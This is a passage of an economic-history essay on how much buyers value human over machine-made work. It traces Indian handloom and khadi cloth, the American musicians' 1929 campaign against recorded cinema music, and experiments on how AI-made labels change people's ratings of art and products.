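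The estimate for handloom cloth probably understates how sensitive buyers were to price. Nobody recorded the price of handloom cloth in the nineteenth century, so Roy reconstructed it from the prices of materials, using the price of raw cotton for hand-spun yarn but the price of finished yarn for mill-spun yarn. As weavers switched to mill yarn, this method makes their cloth appear to rise in price more than it did. However, Nagar also found that buyers responded little to price, using a different series. From 1900 to 1938, the ratio of handloom to power-loom cloth that Indians bought hardly changed, although the relative price changed a great deal. One possible reason is that a family that saved money on the men's dhotis could spend more on the women's saris.

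All of this could have happened even if buyers placed no extra value on human work. A woman who bought a handwoven sari may have cared only about its border, and might have bought a mill-made sari with the same border if one had been available for less.

### Machine-spun yarn on hand looms

Handweavers were among the first to stop buying handmade goods. By the late 1840s, more than nine-tenths of the yarn for the finer cottons of Dacca, a city famous for its muslin, was imported and machine-spun. In India as a whole, according to Roy, hand spinners produced 168 million pounds of yarn in 1860, 107 million in 1880 and almost none by 1900. Nagar cites government tests in which mill yarn was more uniform and withstood strain better than hand-spun yarn of the same count.

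Hand spinners kept a few customers at the very top of the market. The finest Dacca muslins used thread of more than 200 count, which local women still spun by hand. No machine-made cloth competed with these muslins, which weavers made to special order for the Indian elite. Nagar concludes that a change in these customers' taste must have caused the trade's eventual decline.

So most of the "handmade" cloth in the table from 1900 onwards was woven by hand from machine-spun yarn. The change of yarn does not seem to have driven customers away, since handlooms kept their share of the market while hand spinning disappeared. Buyers may not have known about the yarn, but if they had wanted handwork for its own sake, weavers would have had a reason to advertise hand-spun thread and charge more for it.

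The change was a disaster for the spinners. Nagar estimates that their number, converted to full-time workers, fell from about 4.5 million in 1860 to perhaps 0.8 million by 1900. The number of weavers also fell later, because they became more productive. After 1900 many of them adopted the fly shuttle, which English weavers had used since the eighteenth century. Roy (2002), in *Acceptance of innovations in early twentieth century Indian weaving*, argues that they did so as their markets and organisations changed, not because they were losing to the mills. By 1942, 81% of the looms in Madras and 67% of those in Bengal had fly shuttles. In the Punjab only 5% did, possibly because weavers there still used hand-spun yarn, which often broke under the strain.

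Customers bought little more handloom cloth when it became cheaper, so as each weaver produced more, there was less work for the others. Nagar estimates that between 1900 and 1940, output rose by 70% while the number of weavers fell from 2.8 million to 2.1 million. In one town in central India, after officials supplied fly shuttles and the price of cloth dropped, the weavers passed a caste resolution to burn the fly shuttles and go back to throwing the shuttle by hand.

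### The dispute over deindustrialisation

Many Indians remember this history as one of destruction. *The Social Life of Khadi* (Hempson, 2018) quotes an 1835 report by the governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, that "the bones of the cotton weavers are bleaching the plains of India". Early nationalists argued that British rule had ruined India's handicrafts, held back its modern industry and forced artisans onto land that was already crowded. Historians such as Amiya Bagchi and Irfan Habib made a similar case in the 1970s. Roy and Douglas Haynes replied that many artisans survived and that some did well. Haynes followed three towns in western India that became leading centres of cloth production under colonial rule, and The Book Review notes that he does not simply argue for or against decline.

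Both sides accept that Indians made less cloth by hand in 1880 than in 1820, but they disagree about when and why production fell. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson date most of the decline to between about 1750 and 1860. Nagar dates it mainly to the two decades after 1860, when railways carried mill cloth inland, Indian spinning mills expanded, and the American Civil War drove up the price of Indian cotton. Roy puts exports at only 1 or 2% of production in 1795, so the loss of export markets, which older accounts stressed, can explain little of the national decline, though it hurt places such as Dacca far more.

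Nagar built an economic model of India to separate the effects of trade from those of technology. One version closed India to trade but gave it modern textile machinery, and another closed it to trade and kept its old methods. The simulations suggest that technology was the main cause of the fall in employment, so Indian mills would have displaced many of the same workers even if Lancashire had sold nothing in India.

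Indian buyers chose imported cloth freely, but colonial policy helped keep it cheap. In 1880 Indian mills wove only 122 million yards, against 1,334 million yards of imports, so the machine-made cloth that had displaced handweavers by then was nearly all foreign. The colonial government kept to free trade until the 1920s. An independent government might have taxed the imports, which would have given handweavers more time and Indian mills an earlier start, but would also have made cloth more expensive for everyone else.

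### Swadeshi and the Indian mills

The Swadeshi ("of one's own country") movement began on 7 August 1905, as the government's Press Information Bureau notes in *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026). Its supporters in Bengal protested against the British plan to partition the province and asked people to buy Indian goods instead of foreign ones. Indian goods included cloth from steam-powered mills in Bombay.

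Indian mills nearly quadrupled their output between 1900 and 1920, while imports fell by a quarter. The boycott was only one reason, since the mills had been growing quickly before 1905 and the First World War interrupted trade. But the mills evidently profited from the boycott. In *An Instructive Dialogue*, a chapter of his autobiography, Mohandas Gandhi recalls a mill-owner who warned him not to make the same mistake as the "simple-hearted Bengalis". The man said the mills had exploited the boycott and raised their prices at its height. He added that his latest cloth, made from waste, was already selling as far north as the Himalayan valleys, and that he did not need Gandhi to find him more customers.

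The mill-owner argued that India did not make enough cloth to replace its imports. If buyers gave up foreign cloth before Indian mills could produce more, they would only bid up the price of Indian cloth. Gandhi agreed, and wrote in an April 1920 article, reprinted in *Khadi and Mill-cloth/Silk*, that people who merely switched to Indian mill cloth would deprive the poor of it or make it more expensive. India needed more cloth, and mills took a long time to build, so he concluded that people would have to spin and weave it by hand.

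### Gandhi's khadi campaign

Khadi, or khaddar, is cloth spun and woven by hand. Gandhi promoted it mainly to provide work. According to Hempson, Gandhi thought much of the rural population had nothing to do for nearly half the year, and that spinning was the only extra occupation they could take up immediately. It needed little skill and almost no equipment. He chose spinning over weaving partly because it was a dying trade that nobody else was likely to rescue.

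Buyers had to pay a great deal for this. Khadi cost nearly six times as much as mill cloth, according to the news site Scroll.in. Patriotism alone could not justify the difference, because Indian mills also offered patriotic cloth. Suppose a buyer has a human premium of h, including any wish to help the spinners, and also attaches a value a to cloth being Indian. Khadi is a better choice than foreign cloth of equal quality when

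a + h > price of khadi − price of foreign cloth.

Indian mill cloth also provides a, so khadi is the better choice only if h exceeds the price gap. If a length of Indian mill cloth costs 1 rupee and the same length of khadi costs 6, h has to be more than 5 rupees, however much the buyer wants the British to leave. For many people it had to be higher still, because khadi was often coarse and uneven. Gandhi admitted in 1924 that opinion was divided about how long khadi lasted.

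Gandhi tried to raise h by argument. *Economics of Khadi*, a collection of his statements from 1924 to 1946, includes his claim that khadi was not expensive at any price, since nobody would count the cost of freeing an imprisoned relative. He tied khadi so closely to self-rule that buying it became a political act. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, also used compulsion. Scroll.in reports that members who did not wear khadi at official functions lost their votes, and that membership required contributing 2,000 yards of self-spun yarn a month. The fact that Congress politicians wore khadi is therefore weak evidence that they preferred handmade cloth.

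Khadi sales rose and fell with politics. The khadi shop in Princess Street, Bombay, sold 245,515 rupees' worth of cloth in 1922–23, its best year, when Gandhi was in prison. People had thought that wearing khadi would bring self-rule, and with it his release. By November 1925 Gandhi was reporting sales of 168,280 rupees for the current year, the lowest of the four years, and complaining that customers had treated khadi as a temporary necessity.

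Mills soon began to sell coarse cloth as khadi. In 1928 Gandhi saw the sales of this "mill khadi" as a sign of a revolution in taste. He believed that people were asking for rough cloth as a sacrifice and that the millowners were deceiving them. He was probably right about some buyers. Others may have known the cloth was mill-made and wanted the look of khadi without its price, as many Victorian women had wanted the look of handmade lace.

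The best test of what buyers would pay for khadi came in 1935, when Gandhi pressed the All-India Spinners' Association, which ran the campaign, to raise spinners' wages. Spinners were earning one pie an hour, a tiny fraction of a rupee, while weavers earned at least six. The association was reluctant, and according to The India Forum (2025), the higher wages raised the price of khadi, sales fell, and fake khadi from the mills gained ground. Gandhi insisted that any lost sales would be due to "want of love or humanity in the buyer" and not to the price. But these customers had already been paying extra, and many were evidently unwilling to pay more.

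Khadi remained a very small part of what Indians wore. By Roy's figures, hand-spun yarn made up 30 million of the roughly 1,306 million pounds of yarn in 1940, or 2.3%. Some of it came from ordinary commercial spinning, so khadi's share was probably nearer 2%, though the count may have missed yarn that villagers spun for themselves. In the same year, hand looms wove 30% of India's cloth, mostly from mill yarn. Many people would pay for a handwoven sari that a power loom could not match, but few would pay several times the price of mill cloth for khadi, which was plainer and rougher.

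Gandhi might have replied that sales were the wrong measure. He expected townspeople to use at most a tenth of the khadi that India could make. Villagers would spin the rest for their own use, much as they cooked their own food, so the price in shops would hardly matter to them. But by 1938 he accepted that khadi had not spread through the villages as he had hoped, and that for now it depended on the patriotism of city people.

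### Taxes and protected names

After independence in 1947, the government supported handmade cloth through the law and the tax system, starting by protecting the name "khadi". A 1934 law against misuse of the name had not stopped traders from selling fakes. While the Indian Legislative Assembly (1933) was considering that law, one committee member wanted the term to cover only coarse cotton. Gandhi had already rejected this idea, arguing that hand-spun, handwoven cloth was khadi however fine it was. *The Khaddar (Protection of Name) Act, 1950* adopted his view and extended the name to silk and wool. The cloth had to be handwoven in India from yarn hand-spun in India.

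The *Khadi and other Handloom Industries Development (Additional Excise Duty on Cloth) Act, 1953* put a duty of three pies, or one sixty-fourth of a rupee, on every yard of mill cloth sold in India. The government expected it to raise more than 50 million rupees a year for khadi and handlooms. In the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1953), at least one supporter of the duty admitted that consumers would ultimately bear it. Like the Californians who voted against the kind of eggs they bought, Indians were using politics to support a product that most of them did not choose in shops.

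Subsidies kept khadi going without making it popular. Hempson quotes the anthropologist Richard Fox's verdict that it succeeded "only as a destination for government funds", but thinks that judging khadi by success or failure misses what its organisers learned and built. The Deccan Herald reported that khadi sales rose from 8.7 billion rupees in 2010–11 to 32.2 billion in 2018–19, and put khadi's share of Indian textile production at 8.49%. That share cannot be right. Khadi output was about 171 million square metres, so India would have made only about 2 billion square metres of cloth, but it had already made 11.3 billion metres in 1981–82. Khadi's share of that older total would be about 1.5%, if a metre of cloth is roughly a square metre.

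Handlooms in general had a much larger market. According to figures in a report to the Parliament of India (1982), they produced 3,167 million metres in 1981–82, or 28% of all cloth, close to their share in 1940. By then it was less clear that buyers' choices explained this share. Governments had restricted investment in factory weaving to help handweavers, although small power-loom workshops escaped much of the effect and were already producing 3,993 million metres. The *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* later gave the government power to reserve whole classes of cloth for hand looms.

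### Handlooms today

The most recent official handloom census, for 2019–20, counted 3.52 million workers and 2.82 million looms, according to the Press Information Bureau. More than 72% of the workers were women. NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India* divides the workers into 2.67 million weavers and 0.85 million people in related jobs, such as dyeing and winding yarn. Most are poor. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that 67.1% of handloom households in the same census earned less than 5,000 rupees a month. If buyers are paying a premium for handwork, little of it seems to reach the workers.

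The government still reserves 11 kinds of textile for hand looms and sends inspectors to check that power-loom workshops are not weaving them. The inspections would be pointless unless power looms could now make these textiles at a profit. This is a change from the situation Roy describes, in which handweavers survived because machines could not copy their cloth cheaply.

Handweaving has also changed. NCAER defines a hand loom as one that weaves without any electricity, but the government now subsidises electronic jacquards for handweavers. These devices use digital controls to move individual warp threads, and the Press Information Bureau says they raised average daily production by 55%. Buyers who want handwoven cloth may or may not mind that a computer controls which threads are lifted.

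Since 2006 an official label, the Handloom Mark, has shown shoppers that a cloth is handwoven. Unlike cloth legally sold as khadi, cloth with this label need not be made from hand-spun yarn. The label exists because power-loom cloth can pass for handwoven. In 1927 Gandhi said that the manager of a khadi shop needed to know how to tell real khadi from imitations, which suggests that many customers could not.

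The Press Information Bureau does not estimate how much power-loom cloth traders sell as handwoven. But traders would have no reason to lie about the loom unless some customers preferred handwoven cloth even when they could not see the difference. The fakes are therefore better evidence of a human premium than the large sales of handloom cloth in 1900, when buyers could get many patterns only from a handweaver. Some of today's customers, though, may prefer handwoven cloth because they expect it to last longer or hang better. By the end of June 2026 the government had issued 29,402 registrations for the mark, but only 815 shops were selling cloth that carried it, so most Indian shoppers still have to trust what the seller tells them.

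## The American musicians' campaign against recorded music in cinemas

A filmgoer in 1929 could tell recorded music from an orchestra without a label, because the orchestra sat in full view below the screen. American musicians could therefore ask the public directly to reject a machine's product. The Aylesbury lacemakers had tried this with banners, and Gandhi had tried it with khadi, but the musicians had half a million dollars to spend on advertising.

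### The end of the cinema orchestra

Cinemas almost always showed silent films with live music, played by a pianist in a small town or a full orchestra in a big-city picture palace (Black Gate, *A Robot Has No Soul*, 2018). Around 22,000 musicians worked in American cinema pits in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), which summarises research by the historian Robin Kelley. They made up about a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union.

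*The Jazz Singer*, which included a few short scenes with sound, came out in 1927. By 1929 nearly half of the country's cinemas had sound equipment, according to Daily Kos' *September 3 The Day the Pictures Spoke*. The equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, and a fifteen-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, so a cinema that replaced its orchestra could in theory recover the expense within four months. The actual savings were smaller because sound films cost cinemas more to show than silent ones, as the union's president, Joseph Weber, later pointed out.

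In his *President's Report to Boston Convention* (International Musician, 1930), Weber gave the union's count of members employed in theatres as 19,250 in 1928–29 and 13,860 in 1929–30, a loss of 5,390 jobs in a year. The count left out most small-town musicians, who did not belong to a union. In 1931 the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that sound had displaced about half of cinema musicians, according to *Labor Troubles*, a chapter on the film industry's workers in these years.

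The musicians began with strikes. In St. Louis they won seven weeks' full pay for sitting idle while sound films played, and one cinema there kept seven players to perform for two or three minutes between films. In 1928 musicians also struck in Des Moines, Omaha and Chicago. Someone bombed a cinema in East St. Louis during a dispute, and the police blamed union activists. In Seattle someone dynamited three cinemas whose manager was in a dispute with the musicians. If musicians were responsible, these attacks were the closest they came to machine-breaking. Some cinemas bought out their orchestras' contracts for between $200 and $46,000, but the layoffs continued.

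Weber thought more strikes would be useless. Musicians had held unusual power over silent cinemas because a cinema that closed for a night lost that night's takings for good, but a cinema with sound could stay open without them. He told the 1930 convention that English workers had destroyed the first weaving machines and that it "availed them nothing". He did not expect much pity from the public either. The union's journal, *International Musician*, wrote in *Machines* (1930) that unemployment caused by machines "never enlists the sympathy of the public". Weber therefore decided to tell filmgoers that they were being cheated, and to say less about the musicians' jobs.

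### The robot and the coupon

The union's first advertisement appeared on 21 October 1929. It showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union asked whether the robot was a success as an entertainer, and said that machines should save people from "ignoble and soulless labor" and leave music to gifted musicians. It called recorded music "canned music" and argued that recordings lacked the player's mood and contact with the audience. One of the last advertisements showed the robot dressed as a nurse, offering a child a dose of canned music.

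According to International Musician's *Millions Want Real Music* (1930), the union accepted the radio and the home phonograph but wanted live music on every well-balanced cinema programme, even with talking pictures. It also complained that cinemas were keeping the savings and charging people for phonograph music they could hear at home for free.

The film industry replied that recorded music was human too. *Mrs. Winter Denies She Said Stupidity Supplants Immorality in Pictures* (1929), a page in the cinema trade paper Exhibitors Herald-World that also covered the campaign, argued that a musician must be in some mood when making a recording, and that sound films brought better music to more people. The first point matters for comparisons with AI-generated songs because human players performed the recorded film scores. The campaign therefore tested how much people valued live performance,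 which is only one possible part of a human premium.

A 2% levy on members paid for the advertising. The union budgeted $500,000 and had spent about $1.1 million by the end of 1931. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* gives the cost as $9 million in 2025 dollars, which is closer to the budget than to the amount spent. Theatre musicians earned about $50 a week, so $1.1 million would have covered about four weeks' wages for the members who lost their jobs in 1929–30.

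On 13 January 1930 the union announced the Music Defense League. Anyone could join by mailing a coupon that listed them as "opposed to the elimination of Living Music from the theatres" and promised no further obligation. Weber (1930) told members in *Amazing Demand for Real Music* that the coupon ran in 900 newspapers and fifteen magazines, and that the union supplied 3,000 ballot boxes for the counters of music shops. Clerks filed the coupons by city so the union could show cinema managers how many local people had signed.

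An advertisement in March claimed that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days. By June the union had more than two million endorsements, and the delegates voted unanimously to continue the campaign, according to International Musician's *Thirty-Fifth Annual Convention, A. F. of M* (1930). In 1932 Weber claimed three million.

Musicians probably recruited many of the people counted in these totals. The journal reported that tens of thousands of coupons had arrived in the first two weeks, a rate that would have produced well under a million in sixty days. But local branches had ordered 500,000 blank coupons within days, and the journal urged each member to sign up at least thirty friends. The union had about 140,000 members, so thirteen names from each would have reached the March total. Many people may have signed as a favour to a musician they knew.

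### Signatures and tickets

Meanwhile, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, by Allegro's figures. The League's March membership equalled about 2% of one week's attendance, and the three million members claimed in 1932 equalled about 3%.

Signing a coupon stated a preference and cost only a stamp, or nothing in a music shop. Some League members also promised to stop buying tickets. One, from Calhoun, Alabama, wrote that the "theatre trust" would "never get another penny from me" until live music returned. Another, from Berwick, Maine, had not been inside a cinema for two years. The union chose which letters to print, so the printed letters do not show how common such refusals were.

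The attendance figures do not show this either. If everyone who had signed by March had gone to the cinema weekly and then stopped, the industry would have lost about 2% of its audience, too little to notice during such rapid growth. We can conclude that most filmgoers kept buying tickets, but not that the League's members were insincere. The coupon contained no request to stay away. Weber wrote afterwards that a boycott "would have fallen flat" and would only have advertised canned music (Weber 1931, in *President Weber's Annual Report*).

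### Why filmgoers kept going

The simplest explanation is that people wanted to hear the actors talk. Let d be what speech in a film is worth to a filmgoer, and m the extra value of live music over recorded music. If tickets cost the same and the films are equally good, the filmgoer chooses a talking film with canned music over a silent one with an orchestra when

d > m.

Suppose that d is 20 cents and m is 15 cents. The filmgoer goes to the talking film, but would have paid up to 15 cents more to see it in a cinema that also had live musicians. Buying a ticket to a talking film therefore shows only that m was smaller than d, and m could still have been large if d was large.

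For many people m was probably small or even negative, because the local orchestra was not very good. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote that the robot's music was "fully as acceptable" as that of most local orchestras. The conductor Walter Damrosch said much the same about small towns, and called the campaign as futile as the hand weavers' resistance to machines. Weber replied that making a necessity cheaper was very different from mechanising an art, and pointed out that Damrosch worked for a radio network. But even an admirer of the robot advertisements, whom Weber quoted with approval, said that the people who liked the advertisements had "never cared" before whether cinema music came from a phonograph or an orchestra.

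Price explains the public's acceptance of recorded music less well than it explained the acceptance of machine-made cotton. The union complained that cinemas kept the money they saved by using recorded sound, which suggests that tickets did not get much cheaper. Filmgoers were not giving up live music to save money, as buyers of machine-made calico may have given up hand-spun yarn. Tickets did not become more expensive either, so filmgoers who only mildly preferred an orchestra had little reason to complain.

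The Depression came too late to explain why cinemas first dismissed their orchestras. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a Fox executive said in July 1929, three months before the Wall Street crash, that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928. The film industry stayed prosperous for the first years of the slump. The Depression hurt musicians more later. By June 1931 Weber was reporting that business was worse than in the silent days, which made cinemas less likely to rehire musicians, and that those who had been displaced could not find work elsewhere.

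Many people also had no cinema with an orchestra to go to, so they could refuse recorded music only by giving up films. The number of union branches with no members working in theatres rose from 134 to 322 in one year, although some small branches had never had any. A Cincinnati film critic wrote to the union that filmgoers "have had no choice in the matter".

Large cities still offered some choice between live and recorded entertainment. Harvard Business Reports (1930) describes a San Francisco cinema with about 3,000 seats that combined sound films with several vaudeville acts and employed musicians. Some of its rivals had stage shows and others showed only films. In 1931 Weber reported that the RKO chain wanted to bring back vaudeville and that Fox had set up a circuit of forty cinemas for travelling stage shows. He took this as proof that the public disliked canned music, and said that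 the more of it a film contained, the more likely it was to flop. The chains must have thought that live acts would sell tickets, but stage shows also had comedians and dancers, and audiences may have grown tired of film musicals. A fairer test would have been to show the same film at the same price with and without an orchestra.

The union's New York branch later tried the boycott that Weber had rejected. In the summer of 1936 nearly 5,000 musicians, actors and supporters met at the Manhattan Opera House, where the branch's secretary proposed a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas that employed no musicians. The branch picketed cinemas, printed 50,000 buttons and gave shops 10,000 window placards. It also dropped Weber's argument about quality, insisting that this was a fight for jobs and not "a fight against canned music". The campaign won nothing, and the branch called it off in July 1937.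 Neither argument had brought the orchestras back, though an earlier boycott might have done better, because by then audiences had been watching sound films for nearly ten years.

### The recording ban

At the union's 1937 convention, the New York delegates proposed a ban on making recordings, but the national leaders opposed it. In 1940 James Petrillo, the combative head of the Chicago branch, succeeded Weber as president. On 1 August 1942, union musicians stopped recording for the record companies, though they could still play at concerts and on live radio.

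The companies got by for a while with singers and reissues of old records. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban for the sake of wartime morale, but Petrillo refused. Decca settled in September 1943 and the last large companies in 1944. They agreed to pay royalties into a union fund that would provide work and income for musicians displaced by recordings. The historian James Kraft calls this the first time a union had made employers pay into such a fund, according to *A New Sound of Music*, H-Soz-Kult's review of his book *Stage to Studio* (1996).

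Petrillo's ban succeeded because it cut off the supply of new recordings and did not need to change anyone's taste. Kraft found that consumers clearly preferred recorded music to live performances by local musicians. But nobody could make new recordings without instrumentalists, except by using voices alone. Pit orchestras had no such power, since a cinema with sound equipment no longer needed them. In 1930 the musicians who could have disrupted sound films were the 250 or so who recorded in the Hollywood studios, and they had gained from the change. An official of the Los Angeles branch had predicted that talking pictures would be "a boon to musicians".

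A union is also easier to organise than an audience. A filmgoer who stayed at home missed a film, and the cinema lost one ticket sale, whatever other people did. The union could order all its members to stop recording at the same time, and the members stood to benefit if the companies gave in.

The musicians won money but did not get their old jobs back. Brooks (1997), in a more critical review of Kraft's book, writes that Petrillo's stated aim in 1942 was to destroy the recording industry and that he failed completely. The dispute also turned Congress against the union, and the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 limited what it had gained. After another recording strike in 1948, the royalties went to the Music Performance Trust Fund. People kept buying records, and a small part of what they spent helped pay for live music they had not chosen to buy.

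### Where live music kept its audience

Live music did better where it was the main attraction or where people wanted to dance than in cinemas, where the orchestra accompanied the film people had paid to see. Weber noted in 1930 that jazz had turned much occasional dance work into steady jobs, though mostly for younger players. Dance clubs, hotels and restaurants continued to hire musicians during the big-band era, until jukeboxes began to replace some bands.

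Radio was the only part of the entertainment business where the Bureau of Labor Statistics found musicians gaining jobs in 1931. Weber did not object to radio, because the musicians played live, even if hundreds of miles away. But one broadcast could reach the whole country, so the work went to fewer musicians. For a time advertisers paid for national programmes with well-known bands, such as Rudy Vallée's, while local stations dismissed their own orchestras and played records.

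## Experiments that tell people, or hide from them, who made a work

Sound films changed the music, acting and stories together, so cinema attendance could not show how much audiences valued live musicians. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing people the same object and varying only what they say about its maker. Any difference in the answers must then come from what people believe about the maker. But participants usually give ratings or imagine buying something, and rarely spend their own money.

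### Handmade, traditional and robot-made goods

In four studies published in 2015, the marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that products were more attractive to people when a seller described them as handmade instead of machine-made. In *Made with Love*, an interview with handWERK, Schreier explains that shoppers expected handmade things to be better, to have taken more work and to differ slightly from one another. He says they also assumed that craftsmen love their craft, since otherwise they would have chosen another job, and felt that some of this love passed through the maker's hands into the product.

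The best evidence that love is part of the appeal of handmade goods comes from gifts. People chose handmade presents, such as wine glasses, more often for someone close to them than for someone more distant. They would also pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. If they had valued handwork only as a sign of quality, they should have been willing to pay more when they wanted the best performance. Still, the extra amount that Schreier found people will pay for goods sold as handmade overstates the human premium, because some of it is for the better quality they expect.

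Not every shopper responds to the label. According to QUT (2025), a follow-up study led by the university's Tuba Degirmenci found that emotional wording about handmade gifts appeals to people who consider a purchase carefully. But she advises shops not to slow down hurried customers with details of how a product was made.

People also favour old methods, which are not always manual. *How Traditional Production Shapes Perceptions of Product Quality* (Wilcox, Laporte and Ward, 2024) reports six experiments in which nearly 2,500 participants rated wine, food, clothing and other products. Those who read that a company used a traditional method rated the quality higher and, in the experiments that measured it, were more willing to buy. In their summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, the researchers count goods made on traditional machines as traditional, so people might now rate socks higher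 if told they were made on a hand-worked stocking frame.

Wilcox and colleagues think that when a company gives up modern efficiency, people believe it cares about cultural heritage and so expect its products to be better. In one experiment, bread made from traditionally ground flour lost its advantage when participants learned that the company was only copying its competitors. In another, traditionally made chocolate lost its advantage when the maker was a multinational. The production method was the same in each case, so participants must have been reacting to the company's apparent motives.

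Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, predicted that people would care more about human labour when buying something to express who they are. In one study, 144 students imagined getting a tattoo or having one removed, and chose between a person and a supervised robot that would do the job equally well. On a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the strongest preference for the person, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one. In another study, 201 people imagined buying parts for their spectacles at the same price whether a person or a robot made them. The average was 4.47 for frames and 3.69 for lenses, which was too close to the midpoint of 3.5 to count as a preference.

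Researchers often express such results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published figures give a d of about 0.6 for the tattoos and 0.4 for the spectacles.

Two further studies used posters of a skull for a doctor's office. Each participant saw two posters, one labelled as a person's work and the other as a machine's, and rated on a seven-point scale which they would be more likely to buy. Half the participants saw the labels swapped. When 322 people chose between a human designer and an algorithm, swapping the labels moved the average answer by 2.08 points if the poster was for decoration, but by 1.05 if it was for explaining anatomy to patients. When 402 people chose between a human painter and a drawing robot, the shifts were 2.32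 and 1.01 points. A printer would have produced the posters in the first study, so handwork cannot explain the preference for the human designer.

Granulo and colleagues also concluded from the first poster study that, when choosing decoration, people disliked the algorithm's work more than they were drawn to the human's. The design cannot show this, because every participant chose between one poster of each kind, so rejecting the algorithm's poster meant choosing the human's.

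They explain the overall preference by suggesting that people want symbolic things to be unique and expect robots to turn out identical copies. In the second poster study, the third of participants who most wanted to be unique cared more about having a human painter when the poster was for decoration, while the third who least wanted to be unique did not. In the spectacles study, the wish for something unusual accounted for about 0.22 of the 0.78-point difference between frames and lenses. Love explained almost none of it, although it had mattered for handmade gifts. Veblen's theory of display predicts much the same results, because other people notice frames and new tattoos more easily than lenses and removed tattoos.

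All four studies used imaginary purchases, and none made the human option more expensive. The answers show that many people placed some extra value on the human option, but not how many would still have chosen it if the robot had been a third cheaper.

### One painting, two labels

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) reported an early large test with AI art. They showed each of 149 people the same 30 paintings, which the website Artbreeder had generated by machine learning. A computer randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created", separately for each participant. Participants answered four questions about each painting on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher they rated paintings labelled "human-created".

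| Question | Effect of the human label (d) |
|---|---|
| How much do you like this image? | 0.17 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 |
| How much money would it be worth? | 0.61 |

An effect of 0.17 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, one randomly chosen person's average score for human-labelled paintings will be higher than another's average for AI-labelled paintings about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. For an effect of 0.61, it will be higher about 67% of the time. The label changed people's opinions of a painting's meaning and value much more than their enjoyment of it.

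The result for money looks the most relevant to markets, but participants only rated the painting's worth on a scale from "none at all" to "worth quite a lot". They did not say what they would pay for it. Someone who had no objection to AI art but expected other buyers to avoid it could reasonably have given the painting a low score.

In a second study with 148 people, Bellaiche and colleagues also asked how much effort each painting seemed to have taken. The human label raised liking by about a quarter of a point on average, but its effect depended on this effort rating. After the researchers adjusted for the other ratings, people liked a painting less with the human label than with the AI label unless they gave it the highest score for effort. This fits the idea that people admire skill and hard work, and suggests that they may give little credit to a person who doesn't seem to have tried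 hard.

Bellaiche and colleagues acknowledge that other experimenters had found little or no difference between human and AI art. Small studies would often miss an effect on liking as small as the one Bellaiche's team found. The team also cites an experiment in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots making it, possibly because the videos made the effort visible.

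### What newer label studies add

Researchers have found the penalty for AI labels in many other settings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, surveys this work. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labeled as AI-made. The penalty predates large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In an earlier experiment, readers of news articles preferred those presented as human-written, even though the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility in a blind test.

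The effect of an AI label seems to depend on whether people think they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed that humans had written some of the others. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Many label experiments present work as such a mixture. Bellaiche's participants saw about 15 paintings with each label, and the participants in *Where does the bias begin?* saw pairs of AI-made paintings, one labelled as human work and the other as AI work. Such experiments may be a good guide to a market in which both kinds of work compete, but a poor guide to one in which everybody assumes that everything is AI-made.

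The label could make human work more attractive, AI work less attractive, or both. *Struggle Premium* cites an earlier experiment in which people valued human art more highly but did not mark AI art down. *Know Your Author* (2026) can distinguish these possibilities. Its participants read short fiction by a single AI system, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or unlabelled, and the unlabelled version provides a baseline for both labels. AI sellers can avoid the effect by leaving their work unlabelled if it is mainly a penalty, but human makers need some way to prove that they did the work if it is mainly a bonus. The baseline is not entirely neutral, because people who see no label may guess who the author was.

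*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out a further weakness of ratings. Participants give them after seeing the work, so a low score might mean that the label changed how the work looked to them, or only that it changed what they were willing to say about it. Someone who thinks people ought to support artists could enjoy an AI-labelled picture and still give it a low score.

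*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 study in the *British Food Journal* in which Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and their co-authors showed people pictures of food with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. The label made people less inclined to buy the food. They also found the labelled pictures less authentic, thought the seller had made less effort, and expected the food to taste worse. The researchers believe these impressions explain why people were less inclined to buy.

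The food in these scenarios was not AI-made, so participants were probably using the picture as a clue about the seller. The label did more harm when the food carried a higher price premium. People may expect more care from an expensive restaurant. A simpler explanation is that when a meal costs almost as much as a customer is willing to pay, a small drop in its appeal can lose the sale. The researchers measured intentions, not orders, so they could not tell how many sales a real restaurant would lose.

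### Favourites in a test without labels

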